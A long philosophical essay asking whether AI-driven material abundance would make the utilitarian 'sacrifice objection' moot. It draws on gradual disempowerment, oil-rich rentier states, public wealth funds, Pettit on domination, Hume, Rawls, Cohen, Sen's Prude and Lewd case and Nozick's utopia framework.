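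Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, and his objection counts against anyone who thinks the outcome is inevitable. But much of that resistance would depend on leverage that AI threatens. A general strike has no effect if nobody employs the strikers, so people would have to organize while their work still matters. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies and countries that hold back may lose out to rivals that don't. If resistance did lead to a serious conflict, some people would be harmed by that too.

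In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that all of humanity would lose power. People would no longer earn wages, but some would still own capital, and a government could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves at more than 50 percent. The leaders of countries and AI companies would also have AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. He guesses that, if developers can make AI systems that do what people want, extreme concentration of power among a few humans is about ten times more likely than every human losing power.

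Davidson's point is a good criticism of the claim that humanity as a whole is in danger. But people who raise the sacrifice objection should find his version at least as troubling, because in it a few owners and officials gain the power that everyone else loses. If AI systems took over because of competition that nobody wanted, no person would have gained at another's expense.

Owning capital protects people only while someone enforces their ownership. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagines a small group of "legacy humans" who legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's but produce nothing and make no decisions. He says it isn't clear that anyone would respect their property rights, though he adds that keeping them alive would be very cheap. Theft would also hurt them more than it hurts people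 now, because they would have no work to fall back on, whereas a plumber who loses her savings can still fix pipes.

### What happened in countries that live on oil?

Drago and Laine compare the future owners of AI to rentier states, which get most of their money from selling a resource such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. They argue that these states suffer from a resource curse, because rulers who don't need productive citizens have little reason to invest in them.

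One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals, though about 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence, because untapped minerals haven't produced any income yet and Congo has been through devastating wars.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog offer a more useful comparison. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

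A ruler who doesn't depend on his people's taxes may therefore treat them well or badly. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and they think this explains why Oman and most of the Gulf monarchies built them. If so, Omanis received a share of the oil wealth because they still had some leverage. Drago and Laine don't expect the threat of revolt to protect people from an AI-rich autocrat, who could detect threats early and put down revolts with drones.

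Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Norway, which was already a stable democracy, put its oil money into a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

This should somewhat reassure people in established democracies. But oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, and the country still needs its nurses, engineers and soldiers. Norway shows that voters can keep control of a very large windfall while the state depends on them for almost everything else. No country has yet tested whether voters could keep control if the state didn't need them.

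The comparison with oil has other weaknesses. Bad government can cause dependence on oil as well as result from it, because a ruler who ruins every other industry has only oil left to sell. AI could also make the problem worse than oil does. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. AI may not give them that reason, and it could also staff an army.

### What could make sharing last?

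If promises are hardest to enforce after AI arrives, people have to secure their share beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this point about power as well as money, arguing that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them in advance. In the bargaining example, the owners would accept a binding promise of 120 before AI arrives but not afterward. The difficulty is finding a way to hold them to that promise once AI has arrived.

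A public wealth fund invests money on behalf of all citizens. Norway spends its fund's returns through the government budget, while Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payments, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. Alaskans could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised larger dividends. Payments from such a fund are secure only to the extent that the public can punish whoever cuts them.

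Another approach is to give people their own shares in companies or computing power. If the workers in the example owned 12 percent of the machines, they would have a fallback of almost 124 and get about 126 after bargaining. The income would already be theirs, so they wouldn't be relying on a promise. A government can stop a payment by leaving it out of the budget, but to take people's shares it has to seize their property openly. People can still lose out. Poor people may sell their shares early, companies may issue new shares to insiders, and the most valuable AI companies may not sell shares to the public.

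The United States took a small step in this direction in 2025 with a law that gives each citizen born from 2025 through 2028 an account with $1,000 invested in American companies. This deposit is about 0.7 percent of the average adult's wealth worldwide, so it would have to be far larger to replace a wage.

Shares in computing power would give people leverage only if they could withhold that computing power. A company that runs a data center can probably cut off the people who own a share of it on paper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one government or company to shut everyone else out, but it wouldn't give the citizens of any one country much leverage over their own government.

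Constitutional rights could forbid a government to cancel payments or elections, but courts depend on officials and police officers to carry out their rulings. If AI systems did the work of those officers, developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders, which would preserve one of the restraints that human soldiers and police now provide. Citizens would then have to make sure that no one could secretly change the systems' instructions.

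AI companies can also promise in advance to give away profits above some very high level. OpenAI initially did something similar by capping what investors could earn and promising that anything above the cap would benefit the world. Drago and Laine noted that OpenAI was changing its structure to remove such limits, and in October 2025 the company replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. Its nonprofit parent kept a stake of about a quarter, so the public may still benefit a great deal. But the company rewrote its promise before it had earned any windfall, when keeping the promise would have cost far less than it might later.

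Drago and Laine conclude that institutions alone won't be stable, and they want to develop and spread technology that keeps people economically useful. They acknowledge that spreading powerful technology also helps people who want to misuse it. Keeping people useful could also reduce output. Suppose a law reserved certain essential jobs for humans. Output would be 900 instead of 1,000, but the owners could make only 700 if the humans walked out. The workers would get 102.5 instead of 7.5. The owners would get 797.5 instead of 992.5, so they would have a strong reason to get the law repealed.

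### Is a generous income enough?

People who receive a good income but have no leverage can complain that the income may not last and that, even if it does, they depend on someone else's goodwill.

The first complaint is about insecurity, and we can estimate how much that insecurity harms workers. Suppose the owners pay the promised 120, but there is some chance each year that they stop for good and leave the workers with 7.5. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, then compared with a worker's old income of 60, a year on 7.5 lowers her well-being three times as much as a year on 120 raises it. She is better off overall only if the owners pay her in more than three-quarters of the years. Over 50 years, she gains on average if the chance of their stopping is 1 percent a year, but loses if it is 2 percent. So doubling people's income can leave them worse off in expectation even if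 the payments are fairly reliable.

A utilitarian can accept all of this. Insecurity lowers expected well-being, so she counts it in the total and has good reason to support institutions that make payments safer. She can add that as output grows, owners need to care less about workers to leave them a given amount. If we treat each group as a single person whose well-being is the logarithm of its income, owners who care about 6.4 percent as much about the workers' well-being as about their own would voluntarily leave the workers 60 out of an output of 1,000. If output were 10,000, owners would leave them the same 60 even if they cared only about 0.6 percent as much about the workers' well-being as about their own.

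The argument from abundance is the best reason to think that powerless people would still live well, since most people care at least a little about strangers. But the owners who end up with the most may not be typical, because those who give little away can invest more and grow richer than the others. Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point, and that it is common sense for people to worry about any lasting arrangement in which they have no power.

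Defenders can also point out that many pensioners and children already live well without leverage. But pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to retire too. Children have parents who love them and who have jobs and votes, and governments want children to become productive adults.

A better example is adults with severe disabilities who will never work. Rich countries spend a good deal on their care, which suggests that goodwill can secure a lot of support for people without leverage. Within living memory, though, many of these countries locked such people in institutions, and conditions improved partly because families and other citizens campaigned for them. If almost everyone lost their leverage at once, few people could still campaign effectively for the rest.

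The second complaint remains even if the payments never stop. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated if someone else can interfere with her at will, even if they never do. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may let the slave do as he likes all his life, but the slave is still unfree because the master could stop him at any time.

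This complaint differs from one about rank, since the slave could object to his position even if he were richer than his master. It also differs from the complaint about insecurity, since someone with a terminal illness might know that her income would outlast her and still resent having to please the person who paid it. People who depend on someone in this way tend to watch what they say, laugh at bad jokes and avoid asking for too much.

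Pettit's account explains why most pensioners have no such complaint. A pensioner with a legal right to her money depends on the state as a whole, but the clerk who handles her file can't cut her off just because he dislikes her. Parents have great power over their children, but the law limits it, and it ends when the children grow up. But an adult living on an allowance that her brother could cancel at will would have reason to complain, however large the allowance was.

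A utilitarian can count the fear and flattery that dependence produces as harms. If she thinks well-being consists of getting what one wants, she can also count the dependence itself, since many people want to be independent. But if well-being is only pleasure and the absence of pain, a dependent person who is contented and never interfered with has lost no well-being, although Pettit would say that this person has lost their freedom.

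A maximizer in control of the world's wealth would have this kind of power over everyone. It wouldn't keep the 120 for itself, but it would keep paying the teacher and the surgeon only while that raised total well-being, whatever it had promised them. Breaking a promise normally makes people less willing to trust you, but a maximizer in control wouldn't need their trust. The teacher's income would be secure only if someone took away the maximizer's power to redirect it. The maximizer would agree to this only if it expected the restriction to raise total well-being, perhaps because it doubted its own judgment.

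## Which conflicts remain when material goods are plentiful?

Suppose someone took away the maximizer's power to redirect people's incomes, so that everyone was both rich and secure. According to step 4 of the argument from abundance, the sacrifice objection would then never apply. That is true only if people who own everything they want have no serious conflicts left. This assumption is much older than AI and has distinguished supporters.

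### Would justice be pointless in a world of plenty?

In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 book on morals, David Hume imagines that nature gives every person everything they could wish for, without any work. He argues that nobody there would think of dividing goods into mine and yours, since anyone whose apple was taken could pick another just as good. Justice would be "an idle ceremonial", as it already is for air and water, which people leave in common although nobody can live without them.

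Hume's examples, fresh air and clean water, are out of date. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* points out that neither raised questions of fair distribution before the industrial revolution. The industry that made clothes and tools cheap also made clean air scarce, and AI-scale industry might make silence or a dark night sky scarce too.

Hume was also thinking mainly of rules about property and promises, but people who own everything they want can still be beaten up. *On the Circumstances of Justice* (Tebble, 2016) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Harrison's reply that if people were sometimes malevolent, they would still need rules to protect them from each other.

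Hume thinks justice ceases to apply when one group is powerless, as well as when goods are abundant. He describes rational creatures who live among us but are too weak to make us feel their resentment. He says we should treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only with our permission. People who had lost all their bargaining power would be in much the same position. On Hume's view, then, AI could end justice by leaving most people powerless as well as by making them rich, and that would reassure few critics of utilitarianism.

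Karl Marx expected abundance to change the rules of distribution too. In *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, he describes a higher phase of communism in which wealth is so abundant that society can adopt the principle "From each according to his abilities, to each according to his needs!" The philosopher G. A. Cohen took this to mean that people would do whatever work they liked and take what they wanted from a common stock without depriving anyone, so nobody would have to decide who gets what at whose expense.

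Cohen thought Marx expected material plenty to end conflict, but he didn't expect this himself. Kandiyali explains in *What Makes Communism Possible?* that Cohen's main reason was ecological. He held that wealth would never be so abundant that nobody had to give up something because of what other people wanted. An AI optimist could reply that fusion power and asteroid mining would overcome the ecological limits. But Cohen (1995), in *Self-ownership, communism, and equality*, also complains that the "Marxist technological fix" served as a way to avoid questions about justice, and this complaint doesn't depend on ecology. People who expect plenty to end all conflict have little reason to work out who should give way if it doesn't.

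Kandiyali disputes Cohen's reading. On his interpretation, people under communism fulfil themselves by providing what others need, so Marx needed to assume only a fairly high level of production and a widespread wish to be useful. If Kandiyali is right, Marx is a weaker precedent for the argument from abundance than he seems, because Marx's communism depends largely on a change in people's motives.

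Rawls gave the most influential account of when justice matters. His "circumstances of justice" are the conditions that make human cooperation both possible and necessary. One is moderate scarcity, where there is enough to make cooperation worthwhile but not enough to satisfy everybody. Another is that people have different aims and beliefs. In a passage that Tebble quotes, Rawls allows that technology might largely overcome scarcity but assumes that deep religious, philosophical and ethical differences would remain.

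Tebble, building on Cohen's later work, concludes that scarcity isn't what makes justice necessary. He imagines a world of unlimited goods with three groups of believers. One group needs a particular temple and doesn't care what else people build. Another needs a different temple and insists that it be the only one. The third forbids temples altogether. There is plenty of stone for both temples, but the three groups still need a rule about what anyone may build.

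Justice can also apply to people who have no need of such rules, a distinction Estlund (2016) draws in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?* Villagers who all divide things fairly out of conviction may have no courts or police, but they are still acting justly. Estlund partly agrees with Hume, accepting that justice does not apply where nothing sets people's interests or opinions at odds. It is hard to see how wealth alone could produce such a world.

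### What would still be scarce?

Korinek, who worked with Stiglitz on compensating workers, dislikes the term "post-scarcity". Economists call a resource scarce whenever its price is above zero, and he expects resources to have prices even in a very rich AI economy, although many will be cheap. He suggests imagining telling people in 1800 that their descendants would be 20 times as rich. They would have found it unbelievable, yet few of those descendants feel that they live beyond scarcity. If a thing has a price, someone else could use it, so a maximizer still has to decide who gets it.

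Most such decisions would be trivial if everyone had plenty. The harder ones concern things nobody can make more of. Hume's apple is easy to replace because the next one is just as good. But suppose a widow lives in the lakeside house where she raised her children, and a novelist would get even more out of living there. A builder could copy the house, and perhaps the lake, and the novelist might be happy with the copy. If he wasn't, and would gain 12 units of well-being from the original while she would lose 10, a maximizer with no better option would move her out. Good copies would make such cases less common, but they wouldn't help with a grave, a holy site or any other place that matters to people because of what happened there.

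Human attention is limited too, since a day has 24 hours however rich people are. Kandiyali points out that even with unlimited goods, caring for children, the old and the sick would still take an enormous amount of work, which he doesn't think technology can do. He may underrate robots, which could probably learn to lift and wash a patient. But a lonely father who wants his daughter to visit won't be satisfied with a robot. Suppose her visits would raise his welfare by 20 units and lower hers by 5. A maximizer could order her to go, but it couldn't order her to be fond of him, which is what he wants. If it could change what people want, as Perrier fears AI systems might, it could also make her fond of him, but many people would consider that worse than sending her against her will.

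An office such as mayor is scarce in the same way as rank. Losing a fair election is not much of a sacrifice, but the mayor also has a say over rules that everyone has to share. Technology can settle some disputes about these rules. If 600 residents want church bells at dawn and 400 want to sleep, the town can pay to soundproof 400 bedrooms. But a country must either give digital minds the vote or withhold it, and either way some citizens will live under a rule they consider seriously wrong. Money is a poor remedy for them, just as a share of a butcher's profits wouldn't end the objections of someone who thinks that eating meat is murder.

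### Which sacrifices were never about wealth?

The standard examples of sacrifice in moral philosophy are seldom about money. In one of the best known, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and giving them his organs. If laboratories could grow organs cheaply, the surgeon would have no reason to consider killing him, because the patients don't need his organs in particular.

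T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives another example. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where fallen equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers could free him at once by shutting down the transmitter for 15 minutes, but this would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, no matter how large the audience. A maximizer would leave him there if enough people were watching.

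A spare transmitter would solve the problem, and a richer society can afford more spares. Even without one, a billion viewers could give Jones a cent each, and he might agree to wait in exchange for the $10 million. But the offer would tempt him less if he were already rich.

Technology can solve part of the problem of coerced medical experiments. Researchers who want to know whether a drug is poisonous could test it on artificial tissue or in a simulation, provided the simulation isn't detailed enough to contain a suffering mind. A substitute is harder to find when researchers want to know how people behave if they think nobody is studying them, because asking for consent would change their behavior.

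Deception has the same feature. Suppose a government could prevent a deadly panic by lying about a danger. The lie works only while people believe it, so the government can't ask for their consent or negotiate a price with them. It could secretly pay them afterwards, but they wouldn't know what the payment was for.

Surveillance is different, because a government can do it openly. To prevent an engineered pandemic, it could offer everyone money for permission to read their messages. People planning an attack would turn the money down, so the scheme would protect the public only if it also covered those who refused. AI could make surveillance less intrusive, for example by reading every message but alerting officials only to signs of a weapon. It could also make surveillance more tempting, because it lowers the cost of watching everyone and may give more people access to dangerous tools.

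The official who could calm a murderous mob by punishing an innocent man would have better options in a rich world too. Forensic evidence might persuade the mob, or police robots might hold it back. If neither worked, he could fake the man's execution and send him to live in comfort under another name. The man would survive but lose his friends and reputation, and the official would have deceived the whole town.

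Technology can remove the reason for a sacrifice when the thing people need, such as an organ or a television signal, can come from another source. It helps much less when the benefit depends on overriding someone, because extra wealth doesn't provide another source of that benefit. A lie works because its hearers don't know the truth, and surveillance works because it reaches people who would refuse it.

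A defender can reply that a prosperous world would probably have fewer mobs and panics, and that a utilitarian has good reasons to protect public trust. Both points seem right, but they show only that such sacrifices would be rare, which is weaker than the "never" in step 4.

### Can a change that benefits everyone violate someone's rights?

The economist Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) gives a reason to think that someone could object even to a change that leaves everyone better off. Sen starts from the idea that some choices are a person's own business. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most of your neighbors would prefer white.

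Sen proves that no method of ranking outcomes can meet three modest conditions at once. The method must work whatever people's preferences are. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it must rank that outcome higher. And it must give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each.

His example involves a racy novel and two men, usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would be even happier if Prude had to read it. The units of well-being below are invented to fit these preferences.

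| Who reads the novel | Prude's well-being | Lewd's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Prude | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Lewd | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Whether Prude reads the novel is his own business, so "nobody" should rank above "Prude". Whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's business, so "Lewd" should rank above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd". The ranking therefore goes in a circle, and whichever outcome we choose, another should rank above it.

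If each man chooses for himself, Prude doesn't read the book and Lewd does. This produces the lowest total, and both men would be 4 units better off if Prude read it instead. A maximizer would therefore make Prude read it. This is a Pareto improvement over leaving them alone, but it forces Prude to read a book he would rather not open. Printing more copies wouldn't help, because Prude objects to what Lewd reads.

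The main reply is that the two men can make a deal: Prude promises to read the novel if Lewd promises not to, and they freely reach the outcome they both prefer. Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude*, a blog post about Cohen's discussion of the case, finds Sen's argument weak for this reason. Nozick held that rights don't rank outcomes but settle certain matters in advance, and any collective choice has to work with what is left. This seems to me the right way to think about rights, and it explains why it was wrong to force Prude, who was entitled to decide even if he would have decided the same way.

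However, the deal is hard to enforce. Once Prude has finished the book, Lewd would gain by reading it too, and someone would have to watch what he reads at home to make him keep his promise. A commenter on Holbo's post argues that a liberal state should refuse to enforce some voluntary contracts, and asks whether a company could let poor people sell themselves into slavery. Holbo answers that a state can rule out extreme contracts and still allow foolish ones. Abundance helps here, since nobody would have to sell their freedom to eat. The unbreakable contracts that MacAskill hopes AI could provide would help with enforcement, but Lewd would then have to live with a machine monitoring his reading.

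Deals also become harder as more people are involved. If a million Prudes object to what a million Lewds read, each Prude has a reason to let the others do the unpleasant reading, and no agreement binds the people who didn't sign it. Even with only two people, Prude might find the bargain shameful and refuse it, although he would prefer its result. A maximizer wouldn't respect his refusal, because doing so would give up 8 units of well-being.

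Another commenter traces the trouble to preferences about how other people live. A utilitarian could ignore these, as Harsanyi ignored envy. If we count only what each man feels about his own reading, Prude leaves the book alone, Lewd reads it, and there is no conflict. But the same rule would ignore a woman's wish that her brother would stop drinking, which is hardly meddling. Adopting Pettit's definition of freedom as the absence of domination doesn't help either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that it leads to a version of the same paradox.

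### Could people with incompatible ways of life live apart?

People who can't agree on shared rules could perhaps have fewer rules in common. The last part of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes a framework in which people are free to found communities of any kind and leave those they dislike. When Nozick wrote, founding a community took land and members who could afford to give up their jobs. AI wealth could pay for thousands of communities, and virtual environments could give each one its own world, with its own climate and architecture.

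This is a good answer to many conflicts. Two of Tebble's three groups of believers could each have a town with the temple they need, if the group that wants only one temple would accept having just one in its own town. The group that wants no temples anywhere would still be dissatisfied, and so would Prude, because his wish is about what Lewd does. A virtual world could surround Prude with simulated neighbors who never read novels, but he would still worry about Lewd unless someone deceived him into thinking the neighbors were real.

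The plan also works much better for the adults who choose a community than for the children born there. Nozick admitted that children were a difficult problem because they need to learn what other ways of life exist, and a community may think it vital that they don't. Suppose some parents move to a virtual village where everyone teaches that there is nothing outside. Their daughter can't ask to leave, because she doesn't know that she could. If outsiders tell her, her parents lose the way of life they moved there for, no matter how rich the family is.

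Leaving a community can be hard even for adults who know what is outside. A woman who leaves a strict religious community today may lose her home and her job, and a guaranteed income could replace what both provided, but not a husband and children who stayed behind. She also needs another community to take her in. If every community can turn people away, using her right to leave might mean living alone in a comfortable flat.

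People could still disagree about what communities may do to their members. Some adults might agree at 20 to rules that allow flogging, and regret it at 40. Someone who ran a private virtual world could fill it with digital minds that suffered and could not leave, and outsiders would find out only if they could look inside. Communities would also need a way to divide energy and computing power among themselves, which would be especially hard if some grew much faster than others.

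A right to leave therefore needs an authority that can enter every community, including those founded to get away from it. If that authority were a maximizer, it would enforce the right only when doing so raised total well-being. Suppose a village has 10,000 contented members and one unhappy woman, who would gain 1,000 units of well-being by leaving. If each of the others would be upset by her departure and lose 1 unit, and the maximizer had no better way to help her, it would keep her there.

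## Does the objection stand even if no one is ever sacrificed?

Suppose the unhappy woman's neighbors stop minding whether she leaves the village, and every other conflict in a rich world is also resolved so that the option with the highest total welfare never leaves anyone worse off. A maximizer would then let the woman go, but only because her neighbors had changed their minds.

An objection is moot if the situation it concerns never comes up, but answering it requires showing that it is wrong about that situation. Suppose a hospital had a rule that let surgeons kill visitors for their organs, and a nurse thought the rule was monstrous. Once the hospital could grow organs, she could stop worrying about the rule, but she would have no new reason to change her opinion of it.

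So even if the argument from abundance succeeded, it would remove the sacrifice objection's practical importance without answering it. That is enough for anyone who wants moral principles only to guide choices people actually face, but not for Cohen. In the blog post *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, Mandle (2009) quotes his view that the question for political philosophy is "not what we should do but what we ...", even when the answer makes no practical difference.

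### Can we trust our judgment about invented cases?

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism against one such case in a 1979 article, *What Is Wrong with Slavery*. *Slaves and Citizens* (2009) explains that Hare imagined a land called Juba, where a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for everyone's good, and poor but free people from a neighboring island regularly ask to become slaves. He accepted that it might be right not to abolish slavery there. But he thought that real masters were unlikely to treat slaves humanely and that owning people would gradually corrupt them. He held that our intuition against slavery is the best one for us to have because it suits the world we live in, but that this doesn't make it a reliable guide to Juba. *Slavery and Utilitarianism* (natcphd, 2013), a forum discussion, quotes Hare's remark that utilitarianism is "exposed to the facts", since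 a utilitarian has to show from history that slavery causes misery.

The facts Hare relies on are about human masters. Owning people might not corrupt an AI system, which could run Juba more kindly than any human elite. In the same discussion, a commenter asks whether a utilitarian should accept slavery if drugs, surgery or genetic engineering made the slaves happy. Hare could have called this a fantasy in 1979, but that answer is less convincing from someone who expects AI to transform the economy, because the technology that creates abundance could also make such cases possible.

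His reply also applies to abundance. If our moral judgment is unreliable outside familiar conditions, we should distrust our impression that people in an unimaginably rich world would have nothing to complain about.

### Is it enough if the calculations come out right?

Rawls claims that each person has an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override (reprinted in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts*, 2015). If utilitarians can reply only that sacrificing people rarely raises total welfare, then whether slavery is wrong depends on what he calls "actuarial calculations".

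Rawls would rather write equal liberties directly into a society's first principles, partly because utilitarian calculations may be wrong. They often rely on assumptions that are only probably true, and people who could secure their liberties outright would be unwise to make them depend on a forecast. Abundance would weaken this reason if everyone could be sure of it in advance, but they can't.

Rawls's other reason applies even if the calculations always happen to favor equal liberties. He sees a real advantage in people announcing to one another, once and for all, that they don't wish things were different. A friend might tell you he would never sell your secrets because he has looked into it and nobody would pay enough. If he is right about the price, your secrets are safe, but his reason might still make you want a different friend.

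A utilitarian could make the same announcement, since people who trust each other are usually happier. But she wouldn't entirely mean it, because if taking away someone's liberty ever raised total happiness, she would think it right to do so.

### Why does a fact count as a reason?

Cohen (2003), in *Facts and principles*, gives a more general argument, which he developed further in a later book. By a fact, he means any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Mandle sets out the argument in three premises:

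1. When a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation relies on a more basic principle, which we would still hold if the fact were false.
3. This can't go on forever, because nobody has an endless supply of principles.

Cohen concludes that every principle that depends on facts rests on a principle that doesn't.

The widow's lakeside house would give a novelist more well-being than it gives her. A utilitarian might say that the maximizer should leave her alone because a builder can make the novelist an equally good copy. On this view, the copy matters because it means that moving the widow out would lower total well-being, and we should produce as much well-being as we can. But that principle holds whether or not the house can be copied, and if it couldn't be, the principle would require the maximizer to move her out.

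Someone who thinks the novelist's pleasure can't make up for the widow's loss would also leave her alone, whether or not a builder was available. That person and the utilitarian agree about what to do but not about why. If Cohen is right, a theory on which you should be spared only because others lose little by it gives the wrong reason for sparing you.

Cohen's argument doesn't show that utilitarianism is false. "Produce as much well-being as possible" is a principle that depends on no facts, so a utilitarian can accept all three premises. But she then has to accept what her principle implies when the facts are unfavorable, and her critics still have to show that these implications are wrong.

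Pogge points out that a principle can depend on facts either by mentioning them or by applying only when they are true. A defender of abundance could therefore say that the principle of maximizing well-being applies only in worlds rich enough that following it sacrifices nobody. With this limit, the principle would never require anyone to evict the widow. But Cohen would ask what explains the limit, and the obvious explanation is that it is wrong to sacrifice people, which is the objection the defender was trying to avoid.

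Mandle doubts that justification runs only from basic principles to particular ones. We are often more confident that slavery is wrong than of any principle that explains why. In a comment on his post, the philosopher Tom Hurka replies that explanation differs from evidence. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but we learn about gravity by watching things fall. Similarly, a basic moral principle could explain our judgments about familiar cases while those judgments are our evidence for the principle. *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003) likewise notes that Cohen's thesis isn't about how people acquire their principles, and that acquiring them does require engaging with the facts.

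Hurka's distinction lets us accept much of what both Hare and Cohen say. Strange cases may be poor evidence about which principle is true, as Hare thinks, but the true principle may still apply to them. Not everyone accepts that basic principles are simply true or false, though. *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism* defends philosophers who remain agnostic about whether there are objective moral facts and ask only which principles we can justify. It argues that Cohen can't refute them without taking a position on questions he wanted to leave open.

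### Does this prove too much?

If a bad verdict in an invented world could refute a theory, few theories would survive. Rawls agrees with utilitarians that first principles may depend on general facts about people and societies. He says a principle meant for every possible world would belong to "the ethics of creation", suitable for a god choosing which world to make.

Rawls also relies on facts to defend his own theory. Once people have equal liberties and fair opportunities, his difference principle allows only those inequalities that improve the prospects of the worst off. Critics object that it would forbid a change that brought better-off people a billion dollars if it cost the worst off a penny. Rawls replies that such cases can't arise in practice, partly because higher incomes usually cover costs such as training. This is much like the reply he criticizes utilitarians for making.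 AI could also weaken Rawls's reply, since people who own machines that do all the work need no training to earn a billion dollars.

Other egalitarians also rely on facts. The philosopher Martin O'Neill, whom Venkatesh discusses in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, objects to unequal wealth because it leads to servility, domination and similar evils. O'Neill accepts that inequality might not always have these effects, but he calls the connection a "deep social fact". Venkatesh replies that the connection between equality and total well-being is just as deep, because wealth does less good for people who already have a lot of it. If relying on facts disqualifies utilitarianism as a defense of equality, it disqualifies O'Neill's theory too.

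This is a good reply as far as wealth is concerned. But whether anyone is sacrificed in a rich world would also depend on facts that are much less secure, including how many digital minds exist, how much they gain from each unit of wealth, and whether the novelist is satisfied with a copy. Any of these could change within a year.

Venkatesh also argues that whether a theory treats something as bad in itself matters mainly when that thing would raise total well-being. If no such cases arose, he would presumably see little left to argue about, whereas Rawls would still want the announcement.

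How much an invented case counts against a principle depends partly on how well we understand the case. Cohen himself found it bewildering to ask which principles would suit adults who lived for only 24 hours. The case of the visitor whose organs could save five patients is much easier to think about, because it involves an ordinary person in an ordinary hospital. Its most unusual feature is how sure the surgeon is that the transplants will work.

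A utilitarian also can't make an exception for the visitor without giving up her only principle. Someone who believes in keeping promises can break one to save a life, because she has other principles to draw on. The case is therefore a real problem for utilitarianism, though not a refutation, since rival theories have problems of their own. The problem is the same whether or not a surgeon ever faces the choice.

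### Can a utilitarian value each person separately?

In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell answers a related charge, that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers of well-being. He agrees that the charge fits one kind of utilitarian, who has a single desire for as much well-being as possible and sees each person as a means to it. If she could save only one of two poison victims, she would be as indifferent between them as someone choosing between a $20 bill and two tens.

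Chappell recommends that utilitarians want each person's well-being for its own sake. Such a utilitarian has one desire for Bob's happiness and another for Sally's, so she feels torn if she can save only one of them. She may decide that a large benefit to Sally outweighs a smaller harm to Bob, but she doesn't think the benefit cancels the harm, and she regrets the harm for Bob's sake. By contrast, nobody regrets spending $5 to earn $10, because both sums are parts of the same wealth.

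But she can't have a separate desire for the happiness of a man she has never heard of. Chappell suggests that her general concern for strangers stands in for the desires she would form if she knew about them. An AI system that knew about everyone could, in this respect, come closer to his ideal than any human.

This does answer the objection, because it works as well in a poor world as in a rich one. It also corrects an assumption behind many versions of the objection, that weighing one person's loss against another's gain requires seeing the two people as interchangeable.

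In *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, Chappell (2025) argues that the charge applies instead to people who refuse to add up harms to different people. He compares Aggregating Amy, who wants each person to flourish, with Generic Jim, whose only desire is that the worst-off person be as well off as possible. Amy thinks torturing five people is five times as bad as torturing one, while Jim thinks it is no worse as long as none of the five suffers more than the one would have. Jim stops caring about someone's pain once he finds somebody worse off. Chappell concludes that Amy, not Jim, treats each victim as a separate person who matters.

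Chappell is right about Jim, but opponents of sacrifice need not be like him. Someone could share all of Amy's desires, want very much for the five patients to live, and still think that the surgeon may not kill the visitor to save them. Nozick's side constraints limit only what we may do to people, so someone can accept them and still care about everyone. Chappell could fairly ask why someone who cares equally about all six would let five of them die. But that question is about whether killing the visitor is wrong, and appealing to separate desires doesn't settle it.

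Chappell accepts that critics may still think utilitarianism gives the wrong verdicts about what to do. A surgeon with Amy's desires would kill the visitor if doing so would produce the most well-being, though she would feel sorry for him.

### What should a powerful AI system aim for?

The people who design a powerful AI system have to choose its objective before anyone knows how rich the world will become, so they can't wait until they know whether the objection is moot. Suppose they are considering a rule that forbids the system to make anyone worse off. Adopting the rule seems right either way, because little would be lost by following it if abundance is real, and people will need its protection if it isn't.

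The earlier example of ten people, one of whom owns 91 of their 100 units of wealth, supports the first half of this argument. After total wealth grows fivefold, letting the rich man keep his 91 units reduces the possible gain in well-being by less than 1 percent. Leaving humans 0.01 percent of a future full of super-beneficiaries would mean an even smaller percentage loss.

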